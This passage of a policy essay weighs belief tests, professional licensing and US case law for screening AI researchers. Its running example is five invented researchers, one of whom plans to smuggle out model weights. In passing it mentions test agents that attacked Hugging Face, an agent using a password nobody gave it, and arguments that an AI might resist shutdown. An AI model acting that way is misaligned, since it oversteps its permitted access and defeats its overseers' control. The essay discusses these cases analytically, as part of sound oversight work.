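The Energy Department, whose laboratories were the main subject of the council's review, later cut its polygraph screening from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. This policy change added no evidence about accuracy. Newer evidence comes from a closer comparison, the tools professionals use to judge whether someone will commit extremist violence. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for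 Violent Extremism* (Brouillette-Alarie, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 studies of six such tools. None of the studies assessed people first and then tracked who became violent. Scores on one tool correlated strongly with past violence (0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect), though results varied widely between studies. But a checklist drawn from the histories of known attackers would be expected to give them high scores. The reviewers think such tools can help professionals notice risks, but advise against basing important security decisions on them alone.

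### From a belief to an act

A belief test works only if it reveals what a person believes and that belief predicts what the person will do. If only three of the company's five saboteurs hold the belief, even a test that identifies everyone's beliefs correctly will miss the other two. Eriksen might want money from a buyer, in which case asking about machine motives would not identify him.

There seems to be no research on whether AI researchers' opinions about machines predict sabotage. The nearest evidence is about political violence. In *Understanding Political Radicalization*, McCauley and Moskalenko (2017) argue that radical opinion and radical action should be treated separately. They estimate that 99% of people with radical ideas never act on them. In polls, at least 5% of Muslims in the United States and Britain said that suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam was sometimes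 or often justified. That is about 50,000 adults in each country, but perhaps only hundreds had taken part in jihadist action. Other people join violent groups without holding radical ideas, for example out of love for someone who is already a member, or for revenge or status.

Opinions are still relevant. *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* (Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues, 2021) also puts the share of radicals who turn to violence below 1%, but reports strong correlations between radical attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Both findings can be true. Suppose that 500 people at the invented company hold some belief, and that 4 of the 5 saboteurs are among them. Supporters of screening will emphasise that holders of the belief are 36 times as likely as other employees to be saboteurs (4 in 500 against 1 in 4,500), while opponents will emphasise that 496 of the 500 are harmless.

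Stronger belief may not mean greater danger either. *Bridging the gap between radical beliefs and violent behavior* (2025) used public information on 2,103 people involved in extremism in the United States. Those with stronger ideological commitment were more likely to engage in civil disobedience (their odds were 1.36 times as high for each step up in commitment). But commitment made almost no difference to the odds of direct violence (1.02) or of involvement in a violent plot (0.95), except among jihadist-inspired extremists, where more committed people were more violent. Everyone in the data was already involved in extremism, so the study can't show whether extremists are more dangerous than ordinary people. But it suggests that an employer shouldn't assume Dunne is more dangerous than a less committed successionist.

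Terrorism may be a misleading comparison because it is much harder than copying a file. A bomber needs materials and some skill, and usually expects to die or go to prison. An engineer with access to a model's weights might need only an afternoon, so a larger share of sympathisers might act. But this is mainly a reason to limit what one person can do that quickly. McCauley and Moskalenko point out that means and opportunity may explain better than motives why so few radicals act. Humam al-Balawi wrote jihadist messages online for months but did nothing violent until Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan, which gave him the chance to bomb a CIA base in Afghanistan. An AI developer controls its employees' access and has little influence over their motives.

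Wolfowicz and colleagues also explain that a measure of attitudes has to be specific to the act it is supposed to predict. "Would you welcome AI successors?" is much less specific than "Would it be right to copy a model's weights without permission in order to free it?" Dunne would answer yes to the first and no to the second, so the second is fairer to him. But the second is also much closer to what Eriksen plans, so he has a strong reason to lie when answering it.

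### What came before known sabotage

*Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) examined computer sabotage by insiders at organisations that run critical infrastructure. It covered 49 cases from 1996 to 2002, and a bad event at work had triggered most of the attacks, according to iTnews' *Secret Service report details traits of insider attacks*. The U.S. Secret Service's *Secret Service and CERT Release Report Analyzing Acts of Insider Sabotage* adds that most of the attackers were former employees who wanted revenge, at least in part. They had received administrator or other privileged access when they were hired.

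These cases all predate modern AI, and someone who sabotaged an AI developer out of pity for a model might behave quite differently. The study also started from known attackers, so it can't show how many angry employees never sabotage anything. Presumably almost all of them don't, and a test for resentment would flag a great many people. Looking only at attackers can also make a bad test look good. Digital Insurance's *Profile of the Insider* reports that 96% of the attackers were men, so a rule that flagged every man would have a sensitivity of 96%. At a company whose staff were three-quarters male, it would flag 3,750 of the 5,000 employees.

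The study is more useful for showing when a company should be careful. When they attacked, 59% of the saboteurs had already left their jobs, so it makes sense to cancel people's access promptly when they leave. Belief tests could make this problem worse. If the invented company dismissed everyone it flagged, about 250 harmless people, many of them with technical skills, would have the kind of grievance that preceded most of these attacks. Very few would want revenge, but the company would have created a risk to remove four saboteurs.

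Fewer than a third of the attackers had an arrest record, so a criminal record check would have missed most of them. Most had planned their attacks in advance, though, which gives colleagues a chance to notice preparations. *Seeing through Troubled Water*, a 2025 article on terrorism, likewise recommends watching for warning signs in behaviour, because radical beliefs don't reliably predict violence. For Eriksen, a warning sign might be an attempt to get access his job doesn't require.

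### Who would lie

Once a company has used a belief test for a few months, its staff and applicants will know which answers pass. If Dunne answered honestly, he would lose a job he does well, although he has no plan to harm anyone. A successionist who planned sabotage would ruin the plan by giving the same answer. That person has more reason to lie than Dunne and is probably less troubled by lying, having already decided to do something much worse.

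Of the 500 believers in the earlier example, 4 are saboteurs. If half of the harmless believers answer honestly but only one saboteur in ten does, the test flags 248 harmless people and, on average, 0.4 saboteurs. A flagged person then has about a 0.16% chance of being a saboteur, only slightly above the 0.1% for the whole staff. If all the saboteurs lie, the test flags only harmless people, so the people it flags are safer than those who pass.

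Polygraphs are meant to detect lies, but the National Research Council worried that the most dangerous people would have the incentive and the resources to learn how to beat them. It thought polygraphs might still deter some wrongdoers and prompt some confessions, because people believe the machine works. It knew of no evidence that a real polygraph produces confessions more readily than a fake that people believe is real. A questionnaire about machine motives wouldn't have even this advantage, because anyone filling it in can see that they control the result.

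An employer could search for old statements instead. Druggan's opinions became known because he posted them on X under his own name. But this works best on people who spoke before they knew they could lose a job over it. Later applicants will delete their posts or never write them, and those with something to hide will be the most careful.

A belief test would still catch a saboteur who was too proud or too careless to lie. An imperfect safeguard can be worth having, but this one would also shut hundreds of honest researchers out of their work.

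### When everyone agrees

People who pass the test by hiding their opinions will probably go on hiding them at work, so a manager may know less about the staff than before the test. Dunne is candid, so his colleagues can argue with him and would notice if he began talking about plans instead of distant hopes. They could no longer do either if he learned to keep quiet.

Open disagreement also helps a group get things right. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people had to say which of three lines was the same length as another, after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. They went along with the actors about a third of the time. When one actor disagreed with the others, people made far fewer mistakes, even if that actor's answer was further from the truth than the majority's. So Abbott's scepticism could help her colleagues speak up even if Brandt is right about AI.

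Comparing lines is much simpler than judging an AI system, but a 2006 experiment by Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found something similar in a harder task. Groups of three had to choose the best of four job candidates, with the important information divided among the members. Groups that began by agreeing on the wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups whose members disagreed at first did better, even when none of them had started with the right answer, because disagreement gave them a reason to compare what they knew.

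Safety reviews depend on this kind of comparison. If three reviewers each miss 30% of the dangerous flaws in a model, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss a given flaw only 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If they share the same assumptions and so miss the same flaws, all three will miss it 30% of the time, and two of the reviewers add nothing. A company that hired only people like Brandt might search hard for power-seeking and overlook a more ordinary fault, while one that hired only people like Abbott might overlook both.

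Like-minded people can also push each other towards more extreme opinions. McCauley and Moskalenko list this as one way groups become radical, and say that isolation strengthens the effect because members have no one else to turn to. Their examples are militant groups, which are much more isolated than a company whose staff go home in the evening and read their critics online. But the staff of a secret project may be unable to discuss their most important decisions with anyone outside it.

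This evidence gives little reason to hire Dunne. The experiments concern disagreements about facts, but his distinctive opinion is a value judgement, which is unlikely to help anyone find a flaw in a model. The evidence mostly supports keeping people who make different predictions, such as Abbott and Brandt. If the company required its safety staff to believe that AI was dangerous, Abbott could say she did and still think most of her tests were a waste of time. Her answer might reassure her manager enough to stop checking what those tests had missed.

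## Licensing AI engineers, and whether a licence could test beliefs

A licensing body that tested people's beliefs could keep them out of the whole occupation rather than a single workplace, because practising without a required licence is illegal whoever the employer is. Licensing bodies also have long experience of deciding who may do dangerous work, so their methods are an obvious model for anyone who wants to control who builds AI.

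### How a professional licence works

Licensing begins when a legislature reserves an activity, such as surgery, or a title for people with a licence. Texas has restricted professional use of the title "engineer" to licence holders since 1937. A board then decides what candidates have to know. American engineers typically earn a degree, pass an exam in the fundamentals of engineering, work for at least four years and pass a second exam in their own branch. Some professions also have an oath. Lawyers must swear one before they can practise, but the oath that medical students recite is mostly ceremonial.

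A licensed professional owes clients a standard of care, meaning the skill and caution that competent members of the profession would use. Clients who are harmed because the professional fell short of it can sue for malpractice. Even if nobody sues, the licensing board can fine the professional, limit their work or take away their licence.

Voluntary certification is much weaker, because people without a certificate may still do the work. Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, defines it as a recognised authority's statement that a person is competent. A licence for a company or a model depends instead on the firm's procedures or the product's safety, and it covers whoever works at the firm. Geoffrey Hinton wants something of this kind. He says in Financial Express' *‘Same as pharma’* that AI companies should have to convince a regulator that a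 system is safe before they release it, as drug companies do.

### Sharma's proposal

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), the Fordham law professor Chinmayi Sharma gives the most detailed plan for licensing AI engineers. She traces harmful AI to engineers who don't know how to build better systems or whose employers tell them not to. In 2020, for example, developers rushed out hundreds of AI tools to help with Covid-19. One review she cites examined 62 models that used chest scans to diagnose the disease or predict its course, and found none fit for clinical use.

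Under Sharma's plan, anyone who builds commercial AI products would need a licence. States issue most American licences, but she wants a federal board because AI crosses state lines easily. Engineers and members of the public would sit on the board, which would have to define AI engineering. Sharma thinks the definition must include training models, but leaves open whether it includes compiling the data or testing the result. She exempts academic research and open-source work, arguing that a doctor studying a new treatment in a laboratory isn't practising medicine.

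Universities would have to teach future AI engineers about safety, security and ethics. Sharma's earlier, shorter version of the plan, *Setting a Higher Bar* (2023), left the licensing body to decide whether candidates needed particular degrees, an exam or some years of experience. Boards and professional associations would then write detailed technical and ethical standards. Her model is the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders, which thousands of experts took six years to produce and the association has revised many times since.

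If engineers train a cancer-detection system on scans from the wrong kind of patient and it misses tumours, patients could sue them for malpractice, even though the hospital was the customer. The court would ask experts in the field what competent AI engineers would have done. A jury may ignore an industry's customs in an ordinary negligence case but has to respect them in a malpractice case, so engineers who had done careful work would have a good defence. Sharma expects employers to pay for the insurance.

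Sharma would also make whoever gives final approval to an AI product answer for all of it, so that they could not blame the people who had chosen the data. This applies a rule from civil engineering. In 1981 a walkway at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed and killed 114 people. An engineer had verbally approved an unsafe change to the design, assuming that a colleague would catch any mistake. A committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers decided that whoever puts their seal on the final design answers for all of it.

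Colleagues and members of the public could report an engineer to the board, which would investigate, hold hearings and impose penalties up to the loss of the licence. The threat of losing a licence would also give engineers some protection from their employers. If the profession decided that publishing the most capable models was against the public interest, Sharma says, Meta could not force its engineers to publish one.

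The exemption for research leaves a gap that matters to people who worry about machine motives. OpenAI was testing, not selling, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Sharma could reply that a company preparing models for sale is already practising, but her board would have to say so. Otherwise the five invented researchers, who work on an unreleased model, might not need a licence.

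### Objections and replies

**AI engineers have no single client.** Doctors put the patient first, but AI engineers work for companies with duties to shareholders, and their systems may affect millions of people who want different things. Sharma answers that other professions already owe duties to strangers. Investors, for example, relied on the work of Enron's accountants without having hired them. This is a good reply, but it only covers cases where the strangers want the same thing. Investors all want honest accounts, and everyone who crosses a bridge wants it to stay up. But if a user tells a chatbot that he means to hurt someone, his privacy conflicts with the other person's safety, and a duty to the public doesn't settle which the engineer should protect.

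**The field has no settled standard of care.** Bryan Choi, another law professor, doubts that a professional standard suits AI engineers, because the field is young and they don't agree on how to do the work. Sharma thinks this is the reason to start, since a board can begin with crude rules against the worst mistakes, such as using data from Mumbai to predict the weather in La Paz, and refine them later. That seems right for statistical mistakes but less convincing for machine motives, because nobody yet has a reliable way to check that a very capable system has only the goals its makers intended. A board could require engineers to run particular tests, but it couldn't promise the public that a system that passed was safe.

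Following custom can also excuse bad practice if the whole industry is careless. An engineer sued for malpractice could cite in their defence the OpenAI spokesman's remark that every major lab had run into the same challenge. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) discusses a similar rule in English law, from the *Bolam* case, under which professionals aren't negligent if a responsible body of professional opinion accepts what they did. The practice must also stand up to "logical scrutiny", so a court could still reject a custom that made no sense.

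**Nobody does the work alone.** Sharma's answer is the seal, but nobody can check a large model's weights the way an engineer can check the drawings for a walkway. AI may also do much of the work. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) points out that licensing rules cannot describe what a credential certifies when the licensed person did not originate the substance of the work. It suggests certifying particular ways of working with AI, or making whoever signs the output strictly liable for it. Strict liability would go further than Sharma's malpractice rule, since even a careful engineer would have to pay.

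**Other countries might not require a licence.** A federal board would spare engineers from satisfying 50 states, but it would have no power over laboratories abroad. When the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote about the plan in *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024), a reader asked how a licence could prevent human extinction if other countries did not require one. Schneier saw the appeal of licensing but was not sure it was feasible. Medicine manages without a worldwide licence because a bad surgeon mostly endangers his own patients, whereas someone could copy a dangerous model to another country in hours. This objection is strong if licensing is meant to prevent catastrophe, but much weaker if the aim is to prevent badly made hospital software.

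**Licences keep competitors out.** Between a quarter and a third of American workers are in licensed occupations, and some requirements are hard to defend. Cosmetologists need, on average, ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. Sharma concedes that professionals who control a board may use it to limit their numbers. She would give practising engineers no more than half the engineers' seats, and use antitrust law against boards that shut people out to protect incomes. She also thinks licences for individuals would help competition, because engineers could take their credentials with them when they leave a big company. Critics say licensing would discourage innovation. She told a Fordham University interviewer, in response, that discovery matters more than bringing products to market, and that research would stay free.

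These safeguards work better against greed than against a shared opinion. A board whose members mostly feared AI could write an exam that people like Abbott, who expects AI to be harmless, would fail. Nobody would make money from this, so antitrust law probably wouldn't help.

### Licences for software engineers

The Texas Board of Professional Engineers voted in June 1998 to license software engineers, and asked the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society for help with the exams. The ACM set up an advisory panel, and in May 1999 the ACM's council declared that licensing was "premature" and would not solve the problems of software quality. A year later the ACM withdrew from its joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society because the committee's work had become too closely tied to licensing.

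The ACM opposed licensing for two main reasons. Software engineers would have had to become Professional Engineers, a status whose exams covered fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. The public would also have taken the licence as a promise that its holder could produce reliable software, and the council thought nobody knew enough to promise that. According to Communications of the ACM, some of the council's advisers hoped licensing would help the field mature, but most feared it would give people a false sense of safety. A supporter of licensing replied in the same magazine that it had a good record of helping disciplines mature. Sharma and Choi are having much the same argument about AI.

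Texas went ahead with licensing and had 44 licensed software engineers by May 2002, a member of the board's advisory committee reported in Communications of the ACM. No software exam existed, but applicants with at least 12 years' experience could skip the exams. Opponents had warned that companies would leave the state, but the committee member knew of no evidence that any had. A bill to halt the scheme had died in committee in 1999. Writers from Rice University, who had also feared harmful effects, told the magazine that they had seen none, that licensing was "basically invisible" in the industry, and that none of their students had asked about it in four years.

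A national exam followed in 2013. The National Society of Professional Engineers helped develop it, along with two IEEE bodies and the Texas board, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). The first five sittings drew 81 candidates in all. NCEES, the council that ran the exam, discontinued it after April 2019. IEEE-USA blamed the general engineering exam that candidates had to pass first, because many competent software engineers lacked the background for it.

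Hadley (2022), in *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States*, reviewed nine policies and called this a "bleak" precedent for licensing AI developers. She thought licensing or certification faced high barriers, was unlikely to catch on voluntarily and would likely have a medium impact. She rated the barriers to auditing systems before release as equally high, but expected audits to have a greater impact. These ratings are her own judgements, not measurements. She advised professional societies to take the lead with a narrow form of licensing or certification, and thought a mandate limited to particular jobs, products or industries would probably be necessary.

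The low numbers are weaker evidence against Sharma's plan than they seem. Texas had generous exemptions and did little to enforce the rule, so most programmers could ignore the licence. Under Sharma's plan, nobody could sell AI products without one, so people would have to take the exam. But the history supports the ACM's worry about testing the wrong things. A compulsory exam in thermodynamics would have kept good programmers out without making software safer, and a compulsory exam in opinions about machines could do the same in AI research.

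### Licensing proposals in 2025 and 2026

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) wants people who design or oversee AI that directly affects public safety to meet the same standards as licensed engineers. This would cover software for a power station but perhaps not a general chatbot. NSPE's position covers qualifications, experience and accountability, but not engineers' views on machine motives.

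The technology author Neal Fishman goes much further. EIN Presswire's *Technology and AI Luminary Neal Fishman Publishes Manifesto Calling for Global Licensing* (2026), a press release for his manifesto, says that no company, university, government or individual should create or train an AI system without a licence. Applicants would have to show technical competence and "ethical fitness". A board might judge fitness by looking for fraud in an applicant's past, which would be a conduct rule. But it could also ask Coyle whether she thinks models have desires that matter morally, and refuse her a licence if it disliked her answer. A law based on the manifesto would need to rule that out explicitly.

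Most other recent proposals would license something other than engineers. A discussion draft released by US House members in June 2026 would license the independent organisations that verify AI systems, according to Digital Policy Alert's *House of Representatives members released discussion draft of Great American Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government's framework for the most advanced models is voluntary in name only. In October an opinion piece, Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, called for public licensing of frontier AI before its makers sell shares. Under all of these, Abbott and Dunne could keep working without disclosing their beliefs.

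### Three examination questions

If a board did license AI engineers, it would have to decide what to ask them about machine motives. Here are three questions it might set:

1. *Shutdown.* Explain why an AI system with a harmless goal might resist being switched off, and give one serious objection to the argument.
2. *Password.* During a test, an agent begins to use a password that nobody gave it. Using the attached procedure, say what you would do in the next ten minutes.
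3. *Agreement.* Do you agree that advanced AI will seek power unless people prevent it?

The shutdown question tests knowledge. A good answer would give Bostrom's reasoning about self-preservation, and might add Thorstad's objection to it. Abbott could get full marks without accepting Bostrom's reasoning. Brandt could lose marks if he was so sure of the argument that he couldn't think of an objection.

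The password question tests whether a candidate can follow a safety procedure. The right answer might be to stop the test, cancel the password, save the records and tell the person in charge. That answer is the same whether the candidate thinks the agent is plotting or malfunctioning. The question would test beliefs if examiners also asked how likely it was that the agent wanted to escape, and marked only high numbers as correct. To test judgement, examiners can give candidates an ambiguous record and accept either reading, provided the candidate takes the required precautions.

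The agreement question is a belief test. It also picks out the wrong people, as the honest answers of the five invented researchers show.

| Researcher | Shutdown | Password | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbott, who expects AI to be harmless | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Brandt, who expects AI to seek power | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Coyle, who thinks models have morally important desires | Pass | Pass | Either |
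| Dunne, who would welcome AI successors | Pass | Pass | Either |
| Eriksen, who plans to smuggle out a model | Pass | Pass | Either |

Dunne may well agree that advanced AI will seek power, since he hopes it will take over. Eriksen may agree too, and would say so anyway to get the licence. Abbott does her job properly and would regard extinction as a disaster, but she is the only person certain to fail if she tells the truth.

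A supporter of the agreement question could reasonably use the bridge comparison to defend it for the modest claim about unintended goals. But the board could test the same knowledge by asking candidates to describe a documented case, without requiring them to state a belief. For the claim about seeking power, the board has no established answer to mark against.

Sharma's plan gives little support to such a question. She writes that holding a minority opinion isn't malpractice if the opinion belongs to a valid school of thought with responsible authority behind it. Her example is the view that generative AI should only quote text from sources that people can identify, which would rule out most chatbots. Abbott's opinion probably has more support among experts than that one. Extending the same tolerance from opinions to practice could be risky, because an engineer might claim that a respectable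 minority saw no need for safety tests. A board could prevent this by requiring everyone to do the tests.

Medicine already works roughly like this. Sharma told Fordham's interviewer that doctors may not present bloodletting as a cure for epilepsy, however sincerely they believe in it. But a doctor who secretly believed in bloodletting and prescribed the usual drugs would be following the rule. Public statements are harder to classify. Sharma notes that several doctors lost their licences for spreading misinformation about Covid vaccines, which drew some pushback. American courts have limited what boards may ask applicants and how far they may punish professionals for speaking. The board could treat it as misconduct if Abbott told a hospital that a system she hadn't tested was safe, but disciplining her for telling a conference that fears of AI were overblown would be punishing an opinion.

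### An oath to put humanity first

Dana Suskind, a surgeon at the University of Chicago, proposed an oath for AI engineers after watching her son recite one at medical school. She names it after Hinton in her 2025 TIME article, *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here’s What It Should Say*. Engineers would promise, among other things, to use their skills to improve human life, say where their training data came from, build nothing designed to deceive, and not "create tools that cannot be overseen, controlled, or reversed."

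Nearly all of this concerns conduct. Engineers who took the promise about control literally could not help release a powerful open model, because nobody can recall a model once its maker has published the weights. The promise to remember that every dataset contains someone's story concerns a state of mind, and no board could enforce it. Suskind offers her wording as a starting point for people who know the field better.

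Oaths and codes may not change behaviour much. Hadley cites an experiment in which reading the ACM's code of ethics made no difference to how students and professionals answered 11 questions about ethical decisions in software. Reciting an oath in front of one's family may have more effect than reading a code. Sharma hopes that a profession with a shared purpose would develop a more responsible culture. An oath also gives a board clear grounds to discipline someone who breaks it.

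Some people would want a stronger promise, such as "I will put humanity first." This is harder to classify than the exam questions because it could mean two things. It could be a promise about work, that the engineer won't help any AI system to harm people or take control from them. Dunne could swear this honestly even if he doesn't think the future it protects is the best one, because a sincere promise only requires that he intend to keep it. In the same way, a defence lawyer who thinks her client belongs in prison can sincerely promise to represent him as well as she can.

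The words could also mean that human beings matter more than any other beings, actual or possible. Dunne would then have to refuse the oath, and Coyle might hesitate, as might someone who cares a great deal about animals. On this reading the oath is a belief test, and it has the usual weakness of such tests, because Eriksen could swear it without embarrassment.

Even the promise about work won't satisfy everyone who worries about what a successionist would do at a critical moment, because it doesn't change Dunne's hopes. But it gives him a reason to act against them, since acting on them would break his word, and it lets his colleagues hold him to it.

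A board that wanted a conduct rule could avoid the ambiguity by naming the acts it forbids, such as giving a system unauthorised access or disabling the means of shutting it down. It would also have to enforce the oath only against those acts. Suppose Dunne swears the oath, keeps it for ten years, and then remarks at dinner that he would still welcome AI successors. If the board revoked his licence for that remark, the oath would have become a belief test, however carefully it was worded.

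## What the law allows employers and governments to ask

In the United States, a licensing board that revoked a researcher's licence for a remark at dinner would probably lose in court, but a private company that dismissed the researcher for the same remark would probably win. The US Constitution restrains government bodies, including licensing boards, but not private employers, who may generally dismiss people for any reason that no statute forbids. British and European law gives employees of private companies more protection, but only for some kinds of belief.

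No court is known to have ruled on a belief about machine motives. The rulings described here are law, but they concern communists, counsellors and vegans, so applying them to AI researchers is an inference.

### Lawyers and the Communist Party

The nearest American precedents come from bar examiners, who license people to practise law. In the 1950s and 1960s, examiners in several states asked applicants about communism.

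Rudolph Schware joined the Young Communist League in 1932, at 18, during the Depression, and left the Communist Party for good in 1940. He later served in the army, went to law school and told the dean about his past. New Mexico's examiners would not let him take the bar exam. They cited his party membership, some arrests that never led to a trial, and the false names he had used in the 1930s, partly to get work from employers who rejected Jews. In *Schware v. Board of Bar Examiners* (1957), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for him. The Court held that a state may set high standards for lawyers, but each standard must have a "rational connection" with the applicant's fitness to practise. It found that Schware's old membership did not show that he had a bad character now, and that the examiners could not assume he had shared the illegal aims of some other members.

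Raphael Konigsberg told California's bar examiners that he did not believe in overthrowing the government by force, but he refused to say whether he had ever been a Communist. In 1957 the U.S. Supreme Court held that his refusal was not evidence of bad character. The examiners asked again, he refused again, and this time they rejected him for obstructing their investigation. The Court upheld that decision five to four in *Konigsberg v. State Bar of California* (1961). So a state could reject an applicant for refusing to answer a relevant question, even if a truthful "yes" would not have been enough to exclude him.

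The court returned to the subject in 1971, in several cases decided on the same day. Sara Baird, a Stanford graduate, had passed Arizona's bar exam and listed the organisations she had belonged to, including a church choir, the Girl Scouts, the Young Republicans and the Young Democrats. She refused to say whether she had ever belonged to the Communist Party or to any organisation that advocated overthrowing the government by force. Arizona's examiners said a "yes" would only have led to further questions, but they would have rejected her if her answers had shown that she currently favoured a violent overthrow.

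The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Baird by five votes to four in *Baird v. State Bar of Arizona*. Justice Hugo Black, writing for four justices, thought that bar examiners had no right to investigate beliefs in order to exclude people. Justice Potter Stewart supplied the fifth vote on the narrower grounds that the question covered people who had not known what their organisation advocated, and that Arizona had admitted it would reject applicants solely for their beliefs. The five justices did not share an opinion, but all agreed that a state may not act against someone merely because of a belief. In a companion case from Ohio, *In re Stolar*, the Court also rejected a demand that applicants list every club and society they had joined.

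Even Justice Byron White, who dissented, did not defend testing applicants for belief alone. He thought Arizona wanted to find out whether they would advise clients to break the law. In his view, a state need not license a lawyer who believes in violence and intends to act on that belief at work. He and Stewart disagreed partly about what Arizona was asking.

In *Law Students Civil Rights Research Council v. Wadmond*, Stewart joined the four justices who had dissented in Baird's case, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld New York's questions. The state asked whether applicants had joined a group they knew was advocating unlawful overthrow of the government and, if so, whether they had specifically intended to further that aim. It also required applicants to believe in the American form of government. The Court upheld this requirement because New York's authorities interpreted "belief" as only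 a willingness to take an oath to the Constitution in good faith.

The law students who brought the New York case wanted states to give up most character screening and rely on disbarment, malpractice suits and prosecution. Stewart replied that this might be wise policy, but legislatures had to choose it. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry *Konigsberg v. State Bar (1961)*, later cases all but overruled the 1961 decision. That seems too strong, because Stewart's opinion in the New York case still cites the decision for the rule that examiners may exclude someone who refuses to answer.

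If a state licensed AI engineers, asking applicants "Do you agree that advanced AI will seek power?" would probably be unconstitutional for the same reason as Arizona's question, since the board would be rejecting people for their answer alone. Showing a rational connection between the belief and the job wouldn't help the board much, because Arizona had a plausible reason to worry about lawyers who favoured revolution and still lost. The board could probably ask applicants whether they had joined a group that they knew was stealing models, and whether they had intended to help. Dunne could truthfully say no. The board could probably also require an oath to follow safety rules, as long as it treated the oath as a promise about conduct.

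### Teachers and a shipyard machinist

The same limits apply when the state is the employer. In 1962 the private University of Buffalo merged into New York's state university, and its teachers became state employees. They then had to certify that they were not Communists. Harry Keyishian, an English instructor, refused and lost his job. In *Keyishian v. Board of Regents* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the laws behind the certificate. Some were too vague, since teachers could not tell whether carrying the *Communist Manifesto* down the street counted as advocating revolution. The others made party membership a reason for exclusion. The court held that the state cannot exclude even members who know of an organisation's unlawful aims unless they specifically intend to further those aims. It also rejected the idea that the government may require people to give up constitutional rights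 in exchange for a public job.

A year earlier, in *Elfbrandt v. Russell*, the U.S. Supreme Court had struck down an oath for Arizona's state employees. The Court required specific intent because someone may sympathise with an organisation's lawful aims without wanting to achieve them by violence. Under these rulings, neither a belief nor membership is enough to exclude a person, even if the member knows what the group wants. Membership can be enough if the person also intends to further unlawful aims.

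An even closer precedent for a law barring successionists from private AI developers is the case of Eugene Robel, a machinist at a Seattle shipyard and a member of the Communist Party. He had worked there for more than ten years, apparently without incident and without hiding his membership. In 1962 the Secretary of Defense designated the shipyard a "defense facility", where a 1950 law forbade party members to work. Robel stayed, and prosecutors charged him with a crime that carried up to five years in prison.

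The U.S. Supreme Court struck down that part of the law in *United States v. Robel* (1967). It applied even to members who were inactive, unaware of the party's unlawful aims or opposed to them, or employed in jobs that were not sensitive. The government argued that Congress had acted under its power to wage war, but the majority answered that national defence includes defending freedoms such as the freedom of association. The majority declined to weigh security against liberty and held that Congress had to pursue its aim by narrower means.

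Under the ruling, Congress may still keep people out of sensitive defence jobs if they would use those jobs to disrupt production, and the government may still refuse its secrets to people who would use them to harm the country. So a law could probably exclude Eriksen from work with model weights, if anyone could prove what he was planning. But a law excluding everyone who would welcome AI successors would probably fail, because it would also cover Dunne and a successionist who writes billing software.

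A supporter of such a law could argue that the stakes are much higher now, because one saboteur at a shipyard could not have ended humanity. Courts sometimes defer to the government about extreme dangers. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let Congress forbid people to train designated terrorist groups even in peaceful methods. But that law prohibited helping the groups, and people remained free to praise or even join them. For classified work, the clearance system gives the government much more freedom.

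The First Amendment also protects some shocking remarks by government employees. After a gunman shot President Reagan in 1981, Ardith McPherson, a clerk in a Texas constable's office, told a colleague that if they went for him again, she hoped they would get him. The constable fired her. In *Rankin v. McPherson* (1987), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that he had violated the First Amendment, because she was talking about a public matter, the remark had not disrupted the office, and her job did not involve confidential work or policy. If Dunne worked for a government laboratory, he could cite this ruling, but his access to model weights would make his case weaker than hers.

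The government may choose people who share its politics for senior policy posts. A president could therefore refuse to put Abbott or Brandt in charge of AI safety because of their predictions. NIST's ordinary scientists have better protection.

### What licensed professionals may say

A professional's belief may cause them trouble only when they express it to a client. States have long argued that they can regulate what professionals say at work more strictly than what other people say. The Supreme Court rejected a broad version of this argument in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to tell clients that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The majority thought the law was probably unconstitutional and refused to treat "professional speech" as a separate category with less protection. But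 it allowed states to require professionals to disclose uncontroversial facts about their own services, and to regulate professional conduct, as malpractice law does, even if this incidentally affects speech.

In *Chiles v. Salazar*, decided on 31 March 2026, the court considered how far that exception goes. Colorado forbade licensed counsellors to give minors "conversion therapy", treatment intended to change their sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor, offers only talk therapy, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Chiles v. Salazar (2026)*. The court sided with her eight to one. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, found that the law favoured one viewpoint because it let counsellors affirm a young client's identity but not help to change it. The majority also rejected Colorado's claim that it was regulating only conduct, according to the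 Syracuse Law Review's *The First Amendment in Therapy*.

SCOTUSblog explains that the justices sent the case back to the lower courts to apply strict scrutiny instead of striking down the ban themselves, but hinted strongly that it would fail. Under strict scrutiny, Colorado must show that it has a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Bloomberg Government's *Liberal Bloc Splits in Supreme Court's Conversion Therapy Ruling* (2026) reports that Justices Elena Kagan and Sonia Sotomayor joined the majority but thought a viewpoint-neutral law might be a harder case.

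Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, warned that states might no longer be able to use licensing standards or malpractice law against harmful treatments that consist of speech. CAFE's *SCOTUS Ruling Dooms Conversion Therapy Ban* quotes her complaint that the majority had not thought through the consequences. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Chiles v. Salazar* likewise objects that the majority treated a health professional's words as the expression of a viewpoint rather than as part of the care. This worry is serious for medicine but matters less for AI engineering, because engineers mostly train and test systems, and a board could regulate that work without judging anything they say.

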